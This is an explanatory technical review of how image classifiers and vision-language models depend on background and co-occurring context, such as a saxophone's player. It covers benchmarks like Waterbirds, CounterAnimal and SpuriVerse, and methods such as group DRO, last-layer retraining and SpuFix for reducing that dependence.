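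Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally lost less accuracy when the background changed. Their least accurate ImageNet network, at 67.9%, lost 13.6 points, and their most accurate, at 80.0%, lost 7.8. But EfficientNet-b0 lost 11.9 points and ResNet-50 lost 6.0, even though their ImageNet accuracies were within half a point of each other. Barbu and colleagues found that newer networks did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet accuracy showed no sign of closing. A higher ImageNet score is therefore a reasonable sign of progress over several years, but a poor way to choose between two networks with similar scores.

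In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on out-of-distribution inputs. They warn that researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy will, in such cases, miss the models that do best out of distribution, and may never notice that the two accuracies can conflict.

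*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with trucks and buses in which researchers strengthened the link between a vehicle's colour and its class from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but average precision for trucks, a standard measure of detection quality, fell by 21% on test images without the colour bias. The cue was colour, not the surroundings, and the researchers changed the data rather than comparing different networks on the same data.

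Both sides can be right, because ordinary accuracy can rise for different reasons. A saxophone classifier that gets better at recognising the keys and the bell will recognise more saxophones both with and without players, so its ordinary accuracy and its catalogue accuracy will both rise. If most improvements are of this kind, models should fall close to a rising line like those Miller and colleagues found.

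Suppose instead that the classifier comes to rely more on the player, which raises its accuracy on played saxophones by 1 point and lowers it on unplayed ones by 2. Its ordinary accuracy changes by 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 2 = +0.4 points, and its catalogue accuracy by 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.85 points. With these proportions of players, ordinary accuracy rises if the loss on unplayed saxophones is less than four times the gain on played ones, and catalogue accuracy falls if the loss is more than about one nineteenth of the gain. Between those limits, the classifier that scores higher on the ordinary test is less accurate on the catalogue.

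## Do models trained on web-scale data still depend on context?

Models trained on web-scale data still depend on context, though the degree varies with the model and the test. CLIP models, which learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, were 9 to 30 percentage points less accurate on animals against unusual backgrounds than against usual ones. On everyday photographs, models that answer questions about images recognised objects 10 to 20 percentage points less often when something that usually appears with them was missing. They also reported absent objects about 5 to 23 times as often when something that usually appears with those objects was present. Whether web-trained models are more robust than ImageNet classifiers depends largely on the images used to compare them.

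### Learning from captions

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity between image *i* and caption *j* is

s_ij = *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ,

where *u*ᵢ is the image's list and *v*ⱼ is the caption's. Training raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions.

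CLIP therefore needs no fixed list of classes. To classify a photograph, software writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a saxophone", and picks the caption with the highest similarity to the photograph. If the similarities are 0.31 for the saxophone caption, 0.27 for the trombone caption and 0.12 for the goldfish caption (invented numbers), the answer is "saxophone".

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. *ORIC (2025)* describes two kinds. One uses an image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, while the other processes patches of the image together with the text. In both, a language model uses the image information and the question to write the answer. Context can therefore also affect the answer through what the language model learned from text, such as that saxophones go with musicians.

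### More saxophones, and more players

A larger collection contains more saxophones without players. If 80% of saxophone photographs include a player, ImageNet's roughly 1,300 saxophone photographs would include about 260 without one, and a web collection of 100,000 would include 20,000. With that many examples, a model can learn the instrument better, and a player matters less when the instrument is easy to recognise.

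But the proportions may not change. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, and people take pictures for both collections in much the same way. If players still appear in 80% of saxophone images and 15% of other images, a player is just as strong evidence of a saxophone as before.

Captions could make it easier or harder for a model to separate the saxophone from its player. Given "a man plays the saxophone on stage", the model could link "man" to the player and "saxophone" to the instrument. But training matches the whole image to the whole caption, so the model doesn't have to learn these separate links.

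Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested whether naming the context in captions makes CLIP more robust to changes in that context. They continued CLIP's training on images of nine classes, in which the background colour matched the class 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour. When the colours no longer matched the classes, neither kind of caption made the models clearly more robust than ordinary training with class labels did.

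They also proved, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that training can favour the background if its signal is strong enough, varies less than the object's, and nearly always matches the class. In an invented example with two classes, the background signal is twice as strong as the object's, matches the class in 95% of the training pairs, and has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1 for the object's. Their formula then gives an error of at least about 63% on images where the background matches the wrong class, compared with 50% for guessing. The 63% is approximate because the proof covers very large training sets and a match that approaches 100%.

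### Polar bears on grass

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called CounterAnimal from iNaturalist, a website where people share photographs of wildlife. They chose some of ImageNet's animal classes, collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes where its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. In each class, the photographs with the background where accuracy was highest became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was lowest became the "hard" group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

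The researchers chose the photographs based on the failures of a small CLIP network trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION. This model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy fell by 30.2 points, the largest loss of any model tested, which is to be expected given how the photographs were chosen. The other CLIP models, trained on data from 2021 to 2023, lost between 9.4 and 24.2 points.

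Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy group gives a less dramatic result:

| Network | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
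| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |

The ImageNet classifier loses less in each pair, but only by 0.6 to 4.4 points. These classifiers also had the advantage of training on labelled photographs of exactly these classes.

Background is probably not the only cause of the losses, because pose and distance can change along with it. A vulture in a tree has its wings folded, and somebody photographing a dung beetle on a hand stands closer than usual. *Concept Regions Matter (2025)* attributes the losses on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning? (2025)* supports this with a method that separates the object from its background before classification. With this method, the gaps for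 two of the better CLIP models, about 10% and 6%, hardly changed, so the background cannot explain all of the loss.

The Waterbirds dataset avoids some of these problems because its makers pasted the birds onto land and water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models (2022)* reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

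### How the choice of images affects the comparison

Web-trained models do better in other tests. *From What to How (2025)* reports that CLIP was more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers, which compute each class score as a weighted sum of features. The test images included 50 of the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet. But CLIP did worse than the linear classifiers when words were ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing.

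As a made-up example, suppose two models each lose 20 points on 10 of 40 animal classes and nothing on the other 30. If their weaknesses are unrelated, about a quarter of the first model's bad classes will also be bad for the second. On a test made up of the first model's ten bad classes, the first model will lose an average of 20 points and the second about 5. A test made up of the second model's bad classes would give the opposite result, although the models are equally robust.

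CounterAnimal resembles a test based on the first model's failures. Spurious ImageNet resembles one based on the other model's failures, because its makers chose photographs that ImageNet classifiers had mislabelled. Its photographs show the context of a class without the object. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) showed them to four vision-language models from 2024 and asked whether the object was present. LLaVA-v1.6 wrongly answered yes for 12.5% of the photographs, Llama-3.2-11B for 11.0%, Qwen2-VL-7B for 9.5% and GPT-4o-mini for 3.2%. These rates are low, given that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had mislabelled each photograph. However, the vision-language models could answer no, an option that ImageNet classifiers don't have.

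The same models gave false reports for only 0.3% to 2.2% of random photographs from other classes. The context that misleads ImageNet classifiers therefore still affects these models, but much less often.

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), who had earlier worked on Spurious ImageNet, searched for real photographs in which a vision-language model reports an absent object. For PaliGemma and two LLaVA-NeXT models, they found more than 950,000 such photographs across 380 kinds of object, in over 19,000 groups of similar images. This is not an error rate, since they were searching for failures, and the abstract does not separate misleading context from objects that merely look alike. But a model with a low error rate on Spurious ImageNet may still have many such weaknesses of its own.

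Blond hair in CelebA shows a similar problem. Qwen2-VL recognised 96.6% of blond men without training for the task, compared with 40.4% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 mentioned earlier. The comparison is uneven because the ResNet had learned from CelebA's own unbalanced photographs. Qwen2-VL also answered "blond" for 18% of the men and 25% of the women who were not labelled blond. Some of those labels are doubtful, since hair colour is often ambiguous in the photographs.

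### Missed objects and imagined ones

Hosseini and colleagues measured both kinds of error on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. For each kind, GPT-4 listed items that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked the photographs by how clearly they showed each listed item. The researchers compared the top and bottom 100 photographs, using three versions of a yes-or-no question, and reported the item with the largest effect.

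They measured missed objects on photographs that contain the object, and false reports on photographs of related things without it, such as other kitchen items when the object was a toaster. The table gives averages over the kinds of object.

| Model | Present objects recognised, with companion | Without companion | Absent objects reported, with companion | Without companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
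| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B (2024) | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

The differences in recognition are partly due to chance, because the researchers picked the largest of many. To estimate how much chance contributed, they ranked the photographs at random 16 times and took the largest difference each time. For GPT-4o-mini, the random rankings gave 10.6 points on average, about half of the 20.4 points in the table. For Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet, the real companions gave 5.9 points and the random rankings 5.3, which is little evidence that companions affect recognition there.

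Some of the reports counted as false may be correct, because the object may be in the picture after all. The researchers excluded three COCO categories for this reason. They also ran the test on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, using ordinary ImageNet photographs from outside each class. With a diploma in the picture, all five models reported an "academic gown" 25 to 32 points more often. But many of those photographs probably came from the "graduation cap" class and did show a gown, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label.

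The closest example to the saxophone player is the gymnast. In photographs from outside the "balance beam" class, Qwen2-VL reported a balance beam 73.3 percentage points more often when a gymnast was present. The increase was 44.7 points for LLaVA-v1.6, 36.7 for Llama-3.2 and 10.0 for Qwen3.5. Part of the increase may come from the models mistaking other equipment for a balance beam, because the other classes include parallel bars and the horizontal bar.

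In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues removed the object by dropping the image patches that contained it before the model's encoder processed them. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 50.2% of the photographs with the strongest context and 37.2% of those with the weakest. It did so for only 6.6% of black images, so most of these reports depended on something in the picture. That could include the outline of the gap, because the encoder still receives the positions of the remaining patches.

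A model can also make both errors on the same set of pictures, as Qwen2-VL did on Waterbirds. The researchers gave models a definition of "waterbird" and asked whether the picture contained one. Qwen2-VL missed 5% of the water birds on water and 19% of those on land. It reported a water bird in 4% of the pictures of land birds on land and 36% of those on water. The mismatched background therefore raised the rate of false reports by 32 percentage points and the rate of misses by 14.

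### A saxophone with a microphone

The saxophone is one of the 100 classes that Hosseini and colleagues took from Spurious ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore found a context that makes ImageNet classifiers predict "saxophone" in images without one, although the list of classes doesn't identify that context.

The evidence on saxophones is mixed for vision-language models. GPT-4o-mini recognised the instrument 14.0 points more often in the 50 photographs where a microphone was most visible than in the 50 where it was least visible, a difference of 21 answers out of 150, with three questions per photograph. LLaVA-v1.6's largest gap was 20.7 points, for the presence of a photo. Both gaps are above the average of about 8 points that random rankings gave these models across the 100 classes. The largest gaps for Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3.5 were 4.0 to 4.7 points, which could easily be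 chance.

False reports of saxophones were rarer. The strongest companion, a guitar or an amplifier, raised their rate by at most 6.0 points and made no difference for GPT-4o-mini. A player was not the strongest companion for any model, but GPT-4 may not have suggested a player. A microphone usually means that somebody is performing, so its effect on GPT-4o-mini could partly be the effect of a player.

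### Questions with a misleading clue

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines the 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got wrong. GPT-4o classified 1,717 of these errors as caused by spurious features, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, the model answers that the weather is rainy because the image shows an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

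For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points better without the feature. Some of these cases may have passed by chance. If a feature made no difference and a model was right half of the time, the model would still get at least three more images right without the feature about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would pass in about 35% of cases.

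| Model | Original misleading images | Generated misleading images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 (2025) | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models tested did worse than guessing on the original images. GPT-4o scored low because every question was selected from those it had already got wrong. The other models were not used in that first step, so their results are better evidence that different models share the same weaknesses. But the 124 cases are only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, and misleading features may be a small part of why such models fail.

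Objects that usually appear together account for only a third of the 124 cases. In a slightly larger group, the model answers about the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the one in the question. The overall scores therefore measure more than learned context.

A newer test, ContraSense, also does not measure the effect of context alone. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated images that contradict common sense and wrote questions about them. After five people checked the images, 4,698 questions remained. The strongest closed model they tested answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96.04% for people. Only one of the test's five kinds of contradiction is an object in an unlikely place, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom. The others include black bananas and burning ice cubes, and the 36-point gap covers all five.

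The most recent model named here is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model from February 2026. The results for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not hold for their successors.

### Model size, training data and prompts

Larger CLIP models usually lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal. Among models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs from LAION, the drop shrank from 24.2 points for the small ViT-B/32 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Part of the improvement may come from better recognition in general, since the larger models were also more accurate on the easy photographs.

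Size made less difference on the SpuriVerse questions. Llama-3.2 answered 37.9% of the original misleading questions correctly with 11 billion parameters and 31.5% with 90 billion, although the larger model did better on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 33.9% with 7 billion parameters to 37.9% with 32 billion, a difference of only five questions.

Adding more pairs to CLIP's training data helped little. Going from 400 million LAION pairs to two billion reduced the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Selecting the pairs more carefully helped more, and ViT-L/14 lost only 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection about half the size of LAION-2B. These results fit the idea that more photographs taken with the same habits preserve the same associations, but it is unclear whether the filtering changed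 the backgrounds or only removed bad captions.

Newer models are not consistently better. Qwen3.5 made fewer false reports than Qwen2-VL on COCO when a companion was present (6.8% vs. 13.5%) but more on the ImageNet classes (18.8% vs. 12.1%). Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their results to rank models, partly because the strongest companion can differ between models.

The evidence on prompts conflicts. Yang and colleagues asked models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. Accuracy on the original misleading questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama-3.2-11B, and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than two points, so the prompt did more than make the models avoid the obvious answer.

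Hosseini and colleagues found no prompt that removed the effect of context. When Qwen2-VL described the picture before answering, its rate of false reports on Spurious ImageNet fell from 9.5% to 4.0%. But its recognition of Hard ImageNet objects without their usual companions also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%, so the prompt had mostly made it answer yes less often. A prompt that warned about misleading backgrounds and asked for attention to detail raised its rate of false reports to 16.4%.

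Prompts may have limited effect because some of the dependence on context is already in the image encoder. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's encoder, without its language model, and found an average gap of 8.2 points between Hard ImageNet photographs with strong and weak context. The full model's average gap was similar, but the two sets of gaps correlated only weakly across classes (0.25), so the encoder probably explains only part of the full model's behaviour.

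## What reduces a classifier's dependence on context?

Researchers can make a classifier depend less on context by balancing its training photographs, changing the training objective, or correcting the finished network. On Waterbirds, the most common test, the better methods raised accuracy on the hardest group of photographs from 64–75% to around 90%. Most of these methods require someone to name the context and label the photographs that show it. They also tend to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the context helped.

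### Equal shares of players

In the log-odds example, players appear in a share *p*ₛ = 80% of saxophone photographs and *p*ₒ = 15% of the others. A player adds ln(*p*ₛ/*p*ₒ) to the log-odds of "saxophone", and the absence of a player adds ln((1 − *p*ₛ)/(1 − *p*ₒ)). If the two shares were equal, both terms would be ln 1 = 0, and a detected saxophone would get a probability of 0.64 whether or not somebody was playing it.

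Suppose the collection has 1,000 saxophone photographs, 800 of which include a player, and 999,000 other photographs, 15% of which include a player. Lowering the saxophone share to 15% would take 4,333 more photographs of saxophones alone. Raising the other share to 80% would take about 3.2 million more photographs of players without saxophones. Those photographs would also need labels, and ImageNet has no class for a musician without an instrument, so in practice they would have to show people with other objects that do have a class, such as harmonicas.

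Reweighting needs no new photographs. If training counts each photograph of a played saxophone 0.19 times and each photograph of an unplayed one 4.25 times, the 1,000 photographs keep the same total weight, but only 15% of it comes from pictures with players. The drawback is that the 200 photographs of unplayed saxophones now carry 85% of the weight, and a large network can memorise them.

Partial balancing can change a classifier's answer. Adding 1,000 photographs of unplayed saxophones lowers the share with players from 80% to 40%. If the class keeps its total weight in training, the probability the classifier gives to "saxophone" when shown an unplayed one rises from 0.30 to 0.56.

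The share of photographs that include a player also has to match between classes that look alike. If that share is reduced to 15% for saxophones but stays at 80% for trombones, a player becomes evidence against the saxophone and lowers its log-odds relative to the trombone by 1.67.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced Waterbirds to measure this kind of dependence. The classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, whichever scene they are pasted onto. In training, about 95% of the birds of each kind have their usual background:

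| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 |
| Land birds on water | 184 |
| Water birds on land | 56 |

The equivalent groups for the saxophone would be saxophones with and without players, and other objects with and without players. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Researchers usually also report average accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the training images, so the two rare groups together account for only 5% of the weight. The test set has 5,794 images, and *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that its group proportions differ from those of the training set.

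Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when every training bird had its usual background, 73.8% when 95% did, and 91.9% when only half did. Balancing therefore works well when researchers can make the photographs to order. Real photographs of unplayed saxophones would probably also differ from those of played ones in lighting, distance and pose, while pasted birds don't differ in these ways from one background to another.

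### New surroundings for the same object

Software can create some of the missing combinations by cutting out a saxophone and pasting it into photographs of an empty chair or a kitchen table, so that the surroundings no longer predict the label. Image generators can redraw the whole picture. *SAGE* (2026) presents a method that uses generated images to counter spurious correlations.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that generates images aimed at the classifier's own mistakes. It starts with visual counterfactuals, which are photographs edited just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then checks whether the object itself has changed. If the edit removed only the player and the classifier stopped answering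 "saxophone", the teacher would keep the label "saxophone" and the picture would join the training set. The method leaves out edits that turn the saxophone into something else.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses automatic edits, such as background replacement, that an imperfect checker has to approve. In a simplified linear model without noise, a single wrongly approved edit can make the classifier ignore the object. For the saxophone, such an edit could erase the instrument along with its player but keep the label. When training does not fit every example perfectly, the classifier can tolerate some wrong approvals, and it can tolerate more if the correct edits cover more of the misleading context.

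### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, leaves the photographs alone and changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photographs. Group DRO looks for

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group *g*. It minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off.

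For the saxophones that the detector finds in the log-odds example, the classifier that uses context has a loss of about 0.1 on played saxophones and 1.2 on unplayed ones. With 80% played, its average loss is about 0.32. The classifier that ignores players gives every one of these saxophones a probability of 0.64, so its loss is 0.45 on both groups. For these two groups alone, the first classifier is better by the average loss, which ordinary training minimizes, while the second is better by the highest group loss, which group DRO minimizes.

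Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight *q*_g for each group. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(η*L*_g), where η is a step size, and rescales them to add up to 1. The network then learns from each photograph in proportion to its group's weight. If the two saxophone groups start with equal weights and η is 0.1, the unplayed group's weight rises from 50% to about 53% in one step and keeps rising as long as its loss stays higher.

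This objective can fail when a large network memorises its training images. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, training has little left to improve. With standard settings, group DRO reached 100% worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training images but only 76.9% on the test images. For recognising blond hair in CelebA, its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

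Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder by increasing the penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds. This raised worst-group test accuracy to 84.6% with group DRO, but lowered it to 21.3% with ordinary training, because the network no longer fitted the rare groups. They also added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant and *n*_g is the number of images in the group. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

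After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for ordinary training with equal weight on each group, and 91.4% for group DRO. Reweighting thus gave most of the improvement on this test. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with reweighting and 93.5% with group DRO.

All of this requires group labels. Somebody would have to mark whether each training photograph includes a player, for the saxophone and every other class.

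### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that ordinary training often learns the object well enough but gives it too little weight in the final step. To test this, they took networks trained on Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey. The network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% in its worst group on the normal test, but 94% on grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned something about birds before training on Waterbirds, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without using ImageNet weights.

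Deep feature reweighting keeps every layer of a trained classifier except the last, which is replaced with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of photographs from each group. This set would contain as many unplayed saxophones as played ones, with the same balance for other objects. A unit that responds to shoulders would still respond to them, but its response would no longer help to predict the label, so the new layer should give it little weight.

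On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the blond hair task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method needs group labels only for the validation images, which researchers normally set aside for choosing settings, and it takes minutes on one graphics card.

Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network, using the nine broad classes of ImageNet-9. A last layer trained on ordinary photographs correctly classified 86% of objects with random backgrounds and 92% of objects against black. Training it on photographs with swapped backgrounds improved both figures. Training it on equal numbers of ordinary and swapped photographs slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary ones, which they attributed to the background being useful evidence in those photographs.

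Refitting can't recover features that the earlier layers never learned. In the experiment with paired digits and vehicles, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the vehicle features well as long as some training pairs were mismatched, but not when the digits always matched the vehicles. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical images and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Refitting could fail on a saxophone if a unit responds to "keys with fingers on them", because no weight on that unit can separate the keys from the fingers.

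### Subtracting the player's contribution

Neuhaus and colleagues devised a repair, SpuFix, that needs no training at all. It uses the spurious components from their survey of ImageNet. The repaired score is

S_c(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0),

where the sum covers the spurious components of class *c*. The repair removes whatever a spurious component adds to the score and leaves whatever it subtracts.

In the earlier invented example, one component adds 2 points to the saxophone score when there is a player and subtracts 2 when there isn't. SpuFix removes the 2 added points, so the player now makes a difference of 2 points instead of 4. This mainly reduces false alarms, because a photograph of a musician on stage without a saxophone is less likely to be labeled "saxophone". The score of an unplayed saxophone in a shop window stays the same, so the classifier is more likely to recognize it only if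 SpuFix lowers the score of a competing class, such as the trombone.

To repair another network, the software finds the direction in that network's last feature layer that varies most closely with the component's contribution across the training photographs of a class. It then removes the positive part in the same way. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the average AUC on Spurious ImageNet, where a higher AUC means less dependence on context.

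| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the features | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from the Maryland survey | 57.9% | 57.2% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

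The gains are large for the robust networks and small for the others. Even the large gains may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Neuhaus and colleagues had used the same components to find the test photographs. AUC doesn't measure worst-group accuracy, so these figures aren't comparable with those for Waterbirds.

The small losses of accuracy come from classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the crop often leaves out the object. The original network could still get the expected answer from the surroundings, but the repaired one often can't. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of these new errors as a good sign, though the original network would be more useful to someone looking for hockey photographs in an archive.

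### When nobody has labelled the context

Some methods try to identify which photographs belong to rare groups. Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second with more weight on the photographs the first got wrong. In the log-odds example, the classifier that uses context misses 280 saxophones in a million images, and 200 of those have no player. Unplayed saxophones are 20% of the class but 71% of the misses, so the extra weight would mostly go to photographs of unplayed saxophones, though it would also go to unclear or wrongly labelled photographs.

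The table compares Waterbirds results with and without group labels.

| Method | Use of group labels | Worst group | Average | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 63.7% | 97.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Equal weight on groups | Training and validation | 88.0% | 95.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | Sagawa and colleagues |
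| Ordinary training | None in training | 74.9% | 98.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Refitted last layer | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | 93.8% | *SAGE* |

Ordinary training scores 63.7% in one paper and 74.9% in another, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. Still, the methods that don't use labels for the training images come surprisingly close to those that do.

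"Without group labels" can also mean different things. *NeuronTune* (2025) uses it to mean that no group labels are available, as in ordinary training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts Just Train Twice in a middle tier because that method needs group labels for validation. In the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the final version of each method, even those designed to work without group labels, is chosen by worst-group accuracy, which can't be calculated without knowing the groups. Someone whose saxophone photographs have no group labels couldn't choose a version this way and might get worse results than the published ones.

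Guessing which images are difficult works less well when every training image shows the usual context. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares versions of Waterbirds in which 95% and 100% of the birds appear on their usual background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% for ordinary training, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for LfF, a method that also relies on a first network to find difficult images. If every saxophone in the collection had a player, such a method would have no unplayed saxophones to give extra weight.

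### With eight photographs per rare group

Delzer and Bender tested five remedies with far less data. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, including only eight from each rare group, and 200 validation images, including two from each rare group. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The tasks included blond hair, smiles with a watermark added as misleading context, and tissue samples from two hospitals.

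Refitting the last layer did much worse than in the original work. In the version of the blond-hair task with two rare groups, worst-group accuracy was 38.2% before any remedy, 35.8% after refitting and 39.4% after group DRO. The refitting used only 32 photographs, all of them already used to train the network. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this reuse probably put the method at a disadvantage.

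Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best average over the four groups in six of nine tests, and raised worst-group accuracy on that blond-hair task to 52.1%. But Bender helped devise this method, so the comparison is not fully independent. The method also had information that the others didn't, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data. In one version of the hospital task, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

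The researchers also tried to obtain group labels automatically, by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of each photograph the classifier used. In four of the nine tests, the clusters were too poor to use, and in some others, finding them took a lot of adjustment. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because accuracy on a group with two validation photographs can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

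Saxophones in ImageNet would be a less extreme case. If 80% of the photographs showed the saxophone being played, which is an invented rate, about 260 would show it unplayed. One person could find those in an afternoon, but doing the same for all 1,000 classes would be a large project.

### From the player to the stage

Photographs of saxophonists often include a stage, a microphone and an audience, and a remedy aimed at one of these can leave the classifier dependent on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this with the UrbanCars dataset. Each image shows a car in front of a city or country scene, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The scene and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.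 Neither matches in only 0.25% of the images, or 20 of the 8,000 in the training set.

Li and colleagues report that methods designed to reduce one dependence often increased another. This could happen, for example, when two cues carry the same information. Suppose every saxophonist in the training photographs is on a stage, and nobody else is. A linear classifier that keeps its weights small would split the 3.1 points of evidence equally, giving about 1.55 each to the player and the stage. If researchers then vary the stage so that it no longer helps, the classifier gives the player the full 3.1.

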